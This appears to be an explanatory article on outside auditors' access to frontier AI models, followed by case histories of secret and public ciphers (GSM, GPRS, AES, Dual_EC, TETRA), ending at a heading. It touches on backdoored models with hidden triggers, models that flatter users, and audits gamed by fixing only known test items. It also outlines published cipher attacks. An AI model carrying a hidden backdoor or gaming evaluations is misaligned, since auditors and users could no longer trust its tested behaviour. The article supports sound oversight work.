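# Independent security access to frontier AI models: what outsiders can examine, and on what terms

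## What outsiders can see of a closed AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Customers send text and get text back, but they cannot inspect the system that produces it. Independent security access is any arrangement that lets people outside the company examine more than a customer can, to check whether the model resists misuse, whether its safeguards work, and whether the developer's statements about both are true.

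*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access do so under private contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and have a large say in the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results. How much an outsider misses depends on how the service works, so it helps to follow one request through it.

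### One request, six stages

Suppose a customer pastes in the source code of a mail server and asks for a way to break into it. In a typical service, a small separate classifier called an input filter checks the request first and can block it. The service then puts a system prompt before the customer's text, with standing instructions about tone, tools and forbidden subjects. The model processes both and produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, which is the working text that leads up to the answer. An output classifier checks the answer and can stop it. Finally, the company keeps some record of the exchange in its logs.

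Services differ, and some lack one stage or another, but the view from three distances is roughly this:

| Stage | Ordinary user | Paying programmer | Employee with the right permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A refusal | A refusal, sometimes with a status code | The filter's score, threshold and rules |
| System prompt | Usually nothing | Her own instructions, but none that the developer adds | The full text |
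| Model | A product name | A version name, some settings, on some models token probabilities | Weights and activations |
| Reasoning trace | A summary or nothing | A summary or nothing | The full text |
| Output classifier | An answer that stops or changes | Much the same | The classifier's score, threshold and rules |
| Logs | Her own chat history | Her own requests and bills | Records across customers, where the company keeps them |

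A refusal at the end of this chain has at least four possible causes: the input filter, the system prompt, the model's own training, or the output classifier. A vague answer could have any of these causes, or the model may not know how to break into the server. These cases look much alike from outside. The difference matters for security because, if only the input filter stood in the way, an attacker who rewords the request to get past it reaches a model that will help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that someone who has only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters apart from the rest of the system.

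Outsiders can now see less of a model's reasoning trace. In 2025 Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers, still listed one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that returned its full trace. For the Claude 4 models, programmers got a summary written by a different model and had to ask the sales team if they needed the full trace. Anthropic said this was to prevent misuse, but it still billed customers for the full trace. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, programmers cannot get the raw trace. They get either a summary or no readable reasoning, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with their next message. OpenAI lets programmers set how much its models reason, from "none" to "max" for some models, but does not show them the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Programmers can see the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI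 has published, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Logs matter most after something has gone wrong, but they can contain little. Anthropic's documentation of adaptive thinking describes zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not store a customer's data after returning the response. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves later investigators, inside or outside the company, with much less to examine.

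### Four kinds of access

Security testers use the term **black-box access** for sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs, with no other access. It lets outsiders test whether the service, as it runs today, will provide a working attack to someone who asks in the right way, which no published document can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. As Casper and colleagues point out, the results depend on which inputs the tester thinks of, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

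**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, the filter's verdict or the full reasoning trace. In the mail server example, it shows whether the filter stopped the request or the model refused. It also helps with rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of seeing it comply. If she can read token probabilities, she can multiply those of each successive token in an opening such as "Yes, here is how" to get a rough measure of the danger from a single request.

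**White-box access** is full access to the model's internals: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while it runs) and the gradients (how its outputs change when weights or inputs change). This access helps testers look for a backdoor, a secret trigger phrase that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Someone who can only send prompts would have to hit on the phrase by luck. With white-box access, a tester can search systematically, either by using gradients to calculate which changes to the input push the model towards the bad behaviour or by altering the activations directly, though neither method is sure to work.

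A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that a model has none. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by tailoring its answers to their politics. No number of transcripts could prove that it doesn't. But if a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model has little information about the user's politics with which to tailor its answers. This inference is only as good as the classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. Later experiments directly tested the value of deeper access by having auditors examine models with deliberately hidden objectives.

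They use "white-box" only for an evaluator who could copy the weights, and call access without copying "de facto white-box". In their comparison, de facto white-box access supports every test that white-box access does, so one term can cover both for security purposes.

**Outside-the-box access** covers training data, source code, documents, logs and conversations with staff. A typical question is whether the developer knew of a flaw before release and what it then did. Internal test reports might answer that, but examining the model's weights will not. This kind of access is separate from the other three, so someone who has only outside-the-box access cannot run tests on the model.

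The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not settled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes the raw reasoning trace as black-box, though developers withhold it from ordinary customers and it reveals a good deal about what goes on inside the model. The paper classes fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples) as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A statement that evaluators had black-box access therefore leaves unclear exactly what they could examine.

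### Time, information and the levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the kind of model access is only one of three dimensions, another being time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers that sign it, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones, or to work out why a test failed and run it again. Longer windows cause delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version under test is no longer the one customers get.

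The remaining dimension is information, which Charnock and colleagues divide into training data, deployment settings, the developer's internal test results, and its safety measures. A developer can share each of these in more or less detail. In one case of minimal disclosure, OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance takes the developer little effort, and an evaluator cannot check it. Full internal reports would let an evaluator see whether the developer had tested only with its safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

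One dimension of access can only partly make up for another. Token probabilities save a tester days by reducing the number of samples needed, but extensive documentation is of little use to someone without time to read it. Even an evaluator with the full training data will find it hard to detect a backdoor by prompting.

Charnock and colleagues build three access levels from these dimensions. The safeguards-off model in the first row is a version without the usual refusals. Testers use it to measure what the model can do.

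| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box use before release, versions from several points in training, a safeguards-off model, the raw reasoning trace, a switch for the classifiers | Dual-use topics in the training data and topics left out, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, design and measured performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
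| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, classifier responses | AL1 plus tool and sampling settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the classifiers themselves | AL2 plus breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

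Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three phrases in the Code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, though they acknowledge that the Code allows other readings. They describe AL1, the lowest level, as "minimal information", but their own taxonomy grades some of its safeguard details as substantial. AL1 is also more demanding than it looks, and the week of access given for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short to meet it. In January 2026, they considered AL2 clearly within developers' reach and wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

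A similar-looking scale, AAL-1 to AAL-4 from Brundage and colleagues, measures something else, namely how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the trouble with weights

Developers have a reason to limit what outsiders see, because outsiders might leak it. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about how far a security system may depend on secrecy. Their starting point is Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, which holds that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states this a little more strictly, saying that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

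In *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for army ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs specified that this applied to the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. His concern was practical, since an army has to give these things to many people, any of whom may lose them in battle. Correspondents can change a key more easily than they can replace every codebook in the field.

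In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, Schneier (2002) explains that the principle requires only that a system's security would survive publication of its design, not that anyone publish it. Publication also doesn't make a weak cipher strong. Schneier thinks publishing is worthwhile under two conditions: a large group of people must be able and willing to examine the design, and others on the same side must be building similar systems, so that they can learn from the mistakes. Missile guidance algorithms fail the second condition because few friends would benefit from reading them and some enemies would.

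The principle doesn't cover closed frontier models, because the weights are both what a serious reviewer most needs and what a thief most wants. Schneier's test is that whatever has to stay secret "is really part of the key". The weights meet that test, because anyone with a copy can run the model without filters or logs, and can train away its refusals with a small number of harmful examples. But the weights are also the design, since there is no separate blueprint from which a reviewer could work out how the model will behave. A cipher's key is separate from its design. It is a short random number that a reviewer doesn't need to see and its owner can replace in a moment. A developer whose weights leak can train a new model at great expense, but the stolen one will still work.

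Schneier's more modest guideline, to keep the number of secrets small, does carry over. He contrasts ciphers with airline security, which has dozens of secrets (the cockpit door, the screening rules, the bomb detector settings) that can't be reduced to a single key. A hosted AI service resembles airline security. Its weights may have to stay secret, but a filter that works only while nobody knows its threshold is fragile. Showing the threshold to a trusted tester is one way to learn whether a filter has this weakness.

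### A system with one builder

Schneier's condition about other builders deserves more attention because a published cipher receives much of its scrutiny from people who never set out to attack it. Each company that wants the cipher in its phones or bank cards has to read the specification, write its own version, and check that the output matches everyone else's. If two versions produce different output, one of them contains an error or the specification is unclear, and somebody has to find out which.

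The more builders a system has, the more likely it is that at least one will notice a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing a given flaw. A single builder would miss it 90% of the time, while twenty builders would all miss it only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the time. Real engineers share textbooks and code, so their chances are not independent and the true gain is smaller. Much of this scrutiny never happens when few companies are allowed to build a system, as with the secret ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use.

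Each frontier model has only one implementer, with no specification from which a second company could build the same model and compare results. A rival with the same recipe would still end up with different weights. Other companies' models are a partial substitute. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who computed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones, so developers can learn from one another's failures. But this works only for flaws that models share, so someone has to examine a developer's own system to find a backdoor in its model or a mistake in its filter.

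Outside evaluators are the obvious people to reimplement a closed AI system, but this runs against the developer's interest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is what a company with trade secrets fears.

An evaluator who finds a flaw must decide whom to tell. Before researchers routinely published software flaws, companies denied them and did not bother to fix them, according to Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy*. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. But publishing a flaw immediately gives attackers the means to exploit it before anyone has a fix. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure,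 in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. Repairs to a hosted model can be quick because the developer updates the service centrally for every customer. Checking a repair is harder, because an outsider with black-box access who sees the old attack fail still cannot tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw or taught a filter to recognise that one example.

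## Ciphers designed in secret and in public: GSM, GPRS, AES and Dual_EC

The standards bodies that wrote the rules for mobile phones in the 1980s and 1990s kept their ciphers secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. For years, only people chosen by the industry could look for flaws. Outsiders eventually obtained the designs, so it is possible to see what the chosen reviewers let through.

### Who held the GSM ciphers

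GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile phone system, went into service in the early 1990s. Its designers wanted a mobile call to be about as private as a landline call, and it encrypts only the radio link between the phone and the base station. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, by Barkan, Biham and Keller, attributes this modest aim to the politics of the 1980s, when governments did not let civilians use strong cryptography.

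Export restrictions applied to the original GSM cipher, A5/1, so the industry developed a weaker one, A5/2, that it could export as GSM spread beyond Europe. By 2000, about 130 million customers in Europe relied on A5/1 and another 100 million in other markets relied on A5/2, according to *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000). The industry showed both designs only to people with a need to know, under non-disclosure agreements.

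This arrangement was weak because every GSM phone contained the ciphers. The approximate design of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and cryptographers began to analyse it, though some early attacks relied on details that later needed correcting. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the exact design of both ciphers from an actual phone. The GSM organisation then confirmed to Biryukov and colleagues that the published description of A5/1 was correct. *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), a statement by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA, dates the original A5 algorithm to 1987, so the cipher was about twelve years old by 1999.

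Outsiders cannot take apart a hosted AI model in this way. Its developer can therefore use secrecy to prevent outside scrutiny for as long as it likes, whereas secrecy only delayed scrutiny of the GSM ciphers.

### How A5/1 works

A5/1 is a stream cipher. It turns a 64-bit key into a long run of random-looking bits called the keystream. The phone combines each bit of digitised speech with one bit of keystream using XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The other end produces the same keystream and applies XOR again to restore the speech.

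The keystream comes from three shift registers, which are rows of 19, 22 and 23 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. When a register moves, it XORs the bits in a few fixed cells, shifts every bit one place along, drops the last one and puts the XOR result in the empty first cell. At each step the cipher XORs the three registers' last bits to get one bit of keystream.

A5/1 moves its registers irregularly because the cipher would be easy to break if every register moved at every step. Each output bit would then be a simple sum of bits from the starting state, and anyone who had collected enough output could solve the equations. One cell near the middle of each register serves as its clocking bit, and only the registers whose clocking bits agree with the majority move. If the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the first and third registers move and the second stands still. An eavesdropper doesn't know which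 registers move at each step. A given register stands still a quarter of the time, because its bit disagrees with the other two in 2 of the 8 possible cases.

GSM sends a frame of speech every 4.6 milliseconds. For each frame, the phone clears the registers, loads the key and a public frame number, runs the cipher for 100 steps and discards the output, then generates 228 bits of keystream, half for each direction of the call.

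### The attacks of 1999 to 2003

The three registers have 64 cells between them, so the cipher has 2^64 possible states. Biryukov and colleagues list earlier attacks that needed between 2^40 and 2^45 steps. In one, the attacker guesses the 41 bits in the two shorter registers and derives the third register from the output. This would have taken a PC of the time more than a month per key. Briceno had also found that every deployed version of A5/1 set ten of the 64 key bits to zero. This cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 1,024, and customers had no way of knowing it.

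The attack by Biryukov and colleagues does most of its computation in advance. The attacker stores many cipher states on disk, each with the output it produces, and waits for the cipher to pass through one of them during a call. A match becomes likely once the number of stored states multiplied by the number of states seen in the call reaches about 2^64. A PC's disks in 2000 could hold around 2^35 states, and a two-minute call yields about 2^22. The product is 2^57, which is too small by a factor of 128.

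They closed the gap by exploiting flaws in the design. The clocking bits, which decide which registers move, are positioned so that for about 16 steps they are separate from the cells that reach the output. An attacker can therefore choose the two groups independently and construct, without trial and error, all 2^48 states whose output starts with a given 16-bit pattern. He can ignore the rest. The cipher also restarts so often that every state is within a short distance of a starting point from which he can calculate the key.

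One version of the attack needed two minutes of keystream and found the key in about a second. Another needed two seconds of keystream and took several minutes to find the key. Both required a one-time preparation of 2^48 steps, which the three cryptographers sampled extensively but did not run in full. They assumed that the attacker already knew some keystream, and said they made no claims about the practical security of GSM networks.

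A5/2 was much weaker. It has a fourth register, 17 cells long, which alone controls when the other three move. The setup always puts a 1 into one of those cells, so the attacker has only 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities to try. For each one, the attacker knows how the other registers move. Ian Goldberg and David Wagner announced an attack of about that many steps in 1999, soon after Briceno's work. The attack still required knowing part of the conversation.

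In 2003 Barkan and colleagues showed how to break A5/2 without that knowledge. GSM phones add error-correcting bits to a message before encrypting it, so the encrypted message contains regularities that an eavesdropper can use. Suppose the code adds a third bit to every pair so that the three XOR to 0. An eavesdropper who XORs the three encrypted bits gets the XOR of the three keystream bits, because the message bits cancel out. The real code has many relations of this kind. After a few hours of one-time preparation, an attacker with a PC could find an A5/2 key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call.

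The same paper also described a threat to people whose networks never used A5/2. A GSM phone derives its key the same way for every cipher, lets the network choose the cipher, and does not check that the network is genuine. An attacker can therefore record a call encrypted with A5/1 and later set up a fake base station near the phone. The fake station sends the phone the same random number that the real network sent at the start of the recorded call, and tells it to use A5/2. The phone derives the old key again and encrypts with the weak cipher, so the attacker can find the key and decrypt the recording. A stronger cipher on the network would not help as long as the phone still accepted A5/2.

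### How long the broken ciphers stayed

In May 2004 GSMA proposed removing A5/2 from all phones and networks by the end of 2005. Most operators around the world were using it for export reasons, and GSMA assumed that changing to A5/1 would be a minor software upgrade. GSMA also claimed that there were no published attacks on A5/1, although Biryukov and colleagues had published one four years earlier and the 2003 paper to which GSMA was responding contained another.

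*Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a page by Osmocom, a project that writes open-source software for phone networks, reconstructs the withdrawal using meeting reports from 3GPP, the body that maintains the standards. In July 2006 some manufacturers were still reluctant to drop A5/2 because operators, mainly in North America, were using it. GSMA argued that A5/2 protected customers no better than no encryption, and that networks that had not upgraded should run unencrypted instead. Some people worried that phones would then show customers a warning, and were told that operators could turn it off. GSMA reported the removal complete in July 2007.

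That is four years after the attack by Barkan and colleagues. A developer's blog post, *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), gives the delay as eight years, counting from 1999. That seems the fairer figure, since Goldberg and Wagner's attack that year had already left the cipher with almost no strength. The later paper mainly showed that the weakness affected more than just A5/2 customers.

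A5/1 has lasted much longer. Its intended successor, A5/3, was public from the start because 3GPP agreed to the open publication of its specification, test data and evaluation report. But openness did little to speed its adoption. In a May 2007 letter that Osmocom reproduces, GSMA's security group complained that there was "virtually no support" for A5/3, five years after the specification came out. At the end of 2009 the German researcher Karsten Nohl told a conference in Berlin that he had two terabytes of tables for finding A5/1 keys. eWeek's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA* reports a GSMA spokesperson's reply that none of the academic papers had led to a practical attack on live networks.

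GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidelines* (2026) still recommend keeping A5/1 active in phones and networks for old equipment, though they advise operators to prefer A5/3 or its successor A5/4. This leaves even customers with new phones exposed, because A5/3 uses the same key derivation as the older ciphers. As noted in the 2010 blog post, the fake base station attack therefore still works, with A5/1 now as the weak cipher.

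### GEA-1: a 64-bit key with 40 bits of security

GPRS, which added mobile internet to GSM, got its own ciphers. The European standards body ETSI had its expert group design the first, GEA-1, in 1998. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. The requirements called for a cipher that was "generally exportable" and as strong as that condition allowed. The evaluators concluded that it gave adequate protection against eavesdropping. The cipher was secret, but ETSI published these details in its *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998).

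Nohl and Luca Melette reverse engineered GEA-1 in 2011 and broke it on stage in less than 15 minutes, but did not publish the details. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, in 2021. An anonymous source had given them the designs, which they checked against test data and commercial phones.

GEA-1 first mixes the 64-bit key with some public values to make a 64-bit seed. The mixing is reversible, so anyone who finds the seed can calculate the key. The cipher then loads the seed into three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 cells, starting from a different position in the seed for each. A and C have 64 cells between them, but the 2^64 possible seeds give them only 2^40 different joint settings, far fewer than the nearly 2^64 one would expect.

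For example, suppose a seed of four bits, a, b, c and d, fills two registers of two cells each. The first register stores a XOR b in its first cell and c in its second. The second register stores a XOR b XOR c in its first cell and d in its second. Each register can take all four of its possible values, so someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But the first cell of the second register is always the XOR of the two cells in the first register, so together the registers can take only 8 values instead of 16. Flipping both a and b leaves both registers unchanged.

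In GEA-1 the corresponding loss is 24 bits. Beierle and colleagues rewrite the seed as three independent parts: 32 bits that affect only A and C, 24 bits that affect only B, and 8 bits that affect all three registers. A and C together therefore depend on 32 + 8 = 40 bits, and B depends on 24 + 8 = 32 bits.

An attacker can use this split to search the two groups separately. He first calculates what B would produce for each of its 2^32 settings and stores the results in a sorted table of 44.5 GiB. For each of the 2^40 settings of A and C, he then calculates their output and XORs it with a piece of known keystream. If his guess is right, the result is B's output, so a match in the table gives him a candidate for the seed. The search takes about 2^40 steps, or 1.1 trillion, which is 16.8 million times fewer than the 2^64 needed to try every key. Cryptographers therefore say that the cipher has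 40 bits of security. The attack needs 65 bits of known keystream, which an eavesdropper can get from the predictable headers of internet traffic. On four 64-core server processors, the search took 25 minutes on average, after half an hour to build the table.

### Was it deliberate?

To test whether this could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C and the same loading procedure. The loss was under 5 bits in 998,027 of them. The largest loss was 9 bits, which occurred five times. They ran the same test on the other two pairings, A with B and B with C, and the loss never exceeded 11 bits. The number of cases fell by a factor of roughly four with each additional bit of loss. If that rate continued, which nobody has tested, a loss of 24 bits would occur about once in 200 trillion designs.

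So chance is a very poor explanation, and there was a motive. French rules of 1998 relaxed some controls on cryptography that an attacker could break in at most 2^40 trials, which is exactly the strength of GEA-1. The match is imperfect because that exemption covered use and import but not export, and the same rules exempted ordinary mobile phones altogether, though base stations still needed permission for export. The requirements for GEA-1 did not specify which countries' restrictions the designers had in mind. Beierle and colleagues still conclude that the pattern points to a weakness hidden on purpose to limit the cipher to 40 bits. They are more cautious about the reason, saying only that 40 bits might have been the most the authorities would accept. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Amzaleg and Dinur, 2022) calls the weakness "presumably hidden intentionally".

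ETSI did not really dispute this. In June 2021 a spokesperson told the news site Motherboard that the organisation had followed export control regulations, which limited the strength of GEA-1. That explains why the cipher offered only 40 bits of security, but not why it had a 64-bit key. A cipher with a 40-bit key would have been just as easy to break, but operators would have known its strength and users could have taken precautions. In *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, Alich, Askeland and colleagues raise the same objection to a later discovery in another ETSI standard. In the early 2000s few websites encrypted their own traffic, so anyone who broke GEA-1 could read nearly everything a customer sent.

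The successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no comparable trick in it. Their attack on GEA-2 takes as much work as about 2^45 runs of the cipher and needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream. They estimated that the full attack would take four months on the same machines.

Removing GEA-1 was slow even though hardly anyone needed it. ETSI banned it from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found that it was still supported by all six models they tested, which Apple, Samsung, Nokia, Huawei and OnePlus had released between 2016 and 2018. They cite a survey of 100 operators in which none preferred GEA-1. Even so, an attacker with a fake base station could make a phone use it and so recover the key of an earlier session, much as in the attack of 2003. The industry's certification scheme added a test for the ban only after the researchers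 reported the problem, and the test became available in January 2021. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) announced that ETSI had also decided that future phones should drop GEA-2. GSMA still recommends that networks keep GEA-1 active for old devices.

### The AES competition

While ETSI's experts were finishing GEA-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing a cipher in public. It needed to replace DES, a 1970s standard whose 56-bit key had become too short. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a design for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

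| Date | Step | Designs in the running |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 1997 | NIST announces the plan, takes comments on the requirements and issues the call | None yet |
| June 1998 | Deadline for submissions | 21 |
| August 1998 | NIST presents the complete submissions at a first public conference | 15 |
| August 1999 | NIST picks finalists after a second conference and a year of public analysis | 5 |
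| October 2000 | NIST announces the winner after a third conference | 1 |

Each team had to submit a full specification, the reasons for its design choices, the attacks it already knew of, and working code. NIST published these and asked for attacks. Rival teams, who had the skill and a strong incentive, did much of the analysis. Deutsche Telekom submitted a cipher called Magenta, and cryptographers in the audience found a weakness at the conference where the company presented it. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir helped write up the attack, and all three also worked on breaking the GSM ciphers. The telephone industry could have had the same people review its ciphers for free if it had let them read the designs.

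The winner was Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It encrypts data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key, and by 2000 a group that included most of the team behind the rival cipher Twofish had an attack on seven of them, so users knew how much margin was left. NIST's *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal and colleagues, 2000) rated Rijndael's security margin as "adequate" and that of three other finalists as "high". NIST preferred Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility, and anyone who disagreed could see the reasons. The best-known later attack on the full cipher, which Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published in 2011, takes about 2^126.1 steps against a 128-bit key, a loss of about two bits, compared with 24 for GEA-1.

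Openness explains only part of that difference. NIST was looking for the strongest practical cipher, whereas the designers of A5/2 and GEA-1 worked under export limits. A public competition under the same limits would also have produced a weak cipher, but users could not have mistaken it for a stronger one. A5/1 is the better comparison, because its badly placed clocking bits served no export purpose that anyone has identified, and a year of attacks like those on the AES candidates might well have exposed them.

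### Dual_EC: a published standard with a possible trapdoor

Publication worked less well for Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with the support of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Programs need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys.

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. To multiply a point by a whole number, one adds it to itself that many times. This is quick even for huge numbers, but nobody has a practical way to reverse it: given two points Q and dQ on a suitable curve, it is infeasible to find d. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, and printed their coordinates. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and repeats two steps:

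1. It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of the result as its new state, s′.
2. It multiplies Q by s′, takes the x-coordinate of that point, drops the top 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. He sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives him the point s′Q. Multiplying it by d gives d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next state, by step 1. He can use the next output to discard his wrong guesses. He can then calculate every number the generator will produce, though the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d.

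Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They could not calculate d for the official points, so they made their own pair with a known d and showed that 32 bytes of output were enough to recover the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They could tell from the specification that d existed, but not whether anybody had kept it. To find out, they would have needed to know how the designers had chosen Q, which was not in the standard. If the designers had derived both points from a published seed by a fixed procedure, outsiders could have repeated the procedure and ruled out a trapdoor.

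NIST left the generator in the standard. The same document offered three other methods, and Dual_EC was so much slower that many cryptographers doubted anyone would use it. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a software library that other companies built into their products. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. That December, Reuters reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST removed Dual_EC from its recommendations in April 2014.

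NIST withdrew Dual_EC six years and eight months after the public warning, not much faster than the eight years for A5/2. Publication had made discovery much faster, since outsiders found the problem in Dual_EC about a year after NIST issued the standard, while Nohl and Melette demonstrated their attack on GEA-1 13 years after its design. But NIST was free to set the warning aside, and it acted only after leaked documents had made the suspicion publicly embarrassing.

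Some products kept the generator even longer. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, compared successive versions of the software and found that someone had replaced this Q in 2012, five years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Juniper's first repair restored the old Q, and the company said only in January 2016 that it would remove Dual_EC.

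## TETRA: secret encryption in police and emergency radio

ETSI, the standards body behind GEA-1, also wrote TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) in the 1990s, a standard for the handheld and car radios of police, ambulance crews and soldiers. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, says TETRA is used in more than 100 countries and is the most widely used police radio system outside the United States. Airports and harbours also use it, and some companies use it to control pipelines, railway signals and electrical substations remotely.

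ETSI kept TETRA's ciphers secret for more than 25 years, until three researchers at Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio. Unlike in the GSM case, the official responsible for the standard then defended the secrecy at length in an interview, and ETSI abandoned it about three months later.

### A public standard with secret ciphers

ETSI published most of the TETRA standard, including the message formats and the steps a radio and a base station use to prove their identities to each other. It withheld the cryptographic algorithms. One set, TAA1, handles authentication and keys. Four stream ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, encrypt the traffic between radio and base station, each with an 80-bit key according to the public standard. ETSI meant TEA2 for European emergency services, TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere, and TEA1 and TEA4 for general use, though hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

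*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reports that ETSI gave the algorithms to "bona fide" manufacturers who signed a non-disclosure agreement, and kept a register of the recipients. Manufacturers also had to build their radios so that the ciphers were hard to extract. For TEA2, even a company that repaired or destroyed radios needed a licence. These agreements prevented engineers who noticed a flaw from discussing it in public, but did not bind a spy who stole a copy.

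### Getting the ciphers out of a radio

Midnight Blue began its project in January 2021 with a European Commission-funded grant from the NLnet foundation. The researchers could have signed ETSI's agreement, but it would have barred them from publishing. Instead, they bought a radio and took it apart, which was legal and left them free to report what they found.

The researchers first studied radio software that amateurs had posted online. For some models, this software included a large encrypted block, which suggested that the ciphers were in software rather than built into a chip, where they would have been much harder to reach. They chose one of these models, the Motorola MTM5400. A bug in its serial port let them run their own code on the main processor, and from there they took over a second processor that handled the radio signal. The ciphers ran in a protected area of that processor,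 which other code could call but not read.

The researchers got past this last barrier by measuring how long decryption took. The protected area used AES to decrypt the block that held the ciphers, and AES looks up values in a table. The researchers could push part of the table out of the processor's fast memory, so that lookups in that part took slightly longer. They fed in chosen data, timed the decryption repeatedly, and worked out the AES key from the pattern of delays. The weakness was in how the chip ran AES, not in AES itself. They recovered TEA1, TEA2, TEA3 and TAA1, but not TEA4, which was not in any software Motorola offered.

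The researchers then learned that a group at Ruhr University Bochum had already received the TEA1 and TEA2 ciphers from an anonymous source. The group had noticed the main weakness in TEA1 but did not intend to publish. If a university could get the designs this way, intelligence agencies probably had them too.

### An 80-bit key cut to 32 bits

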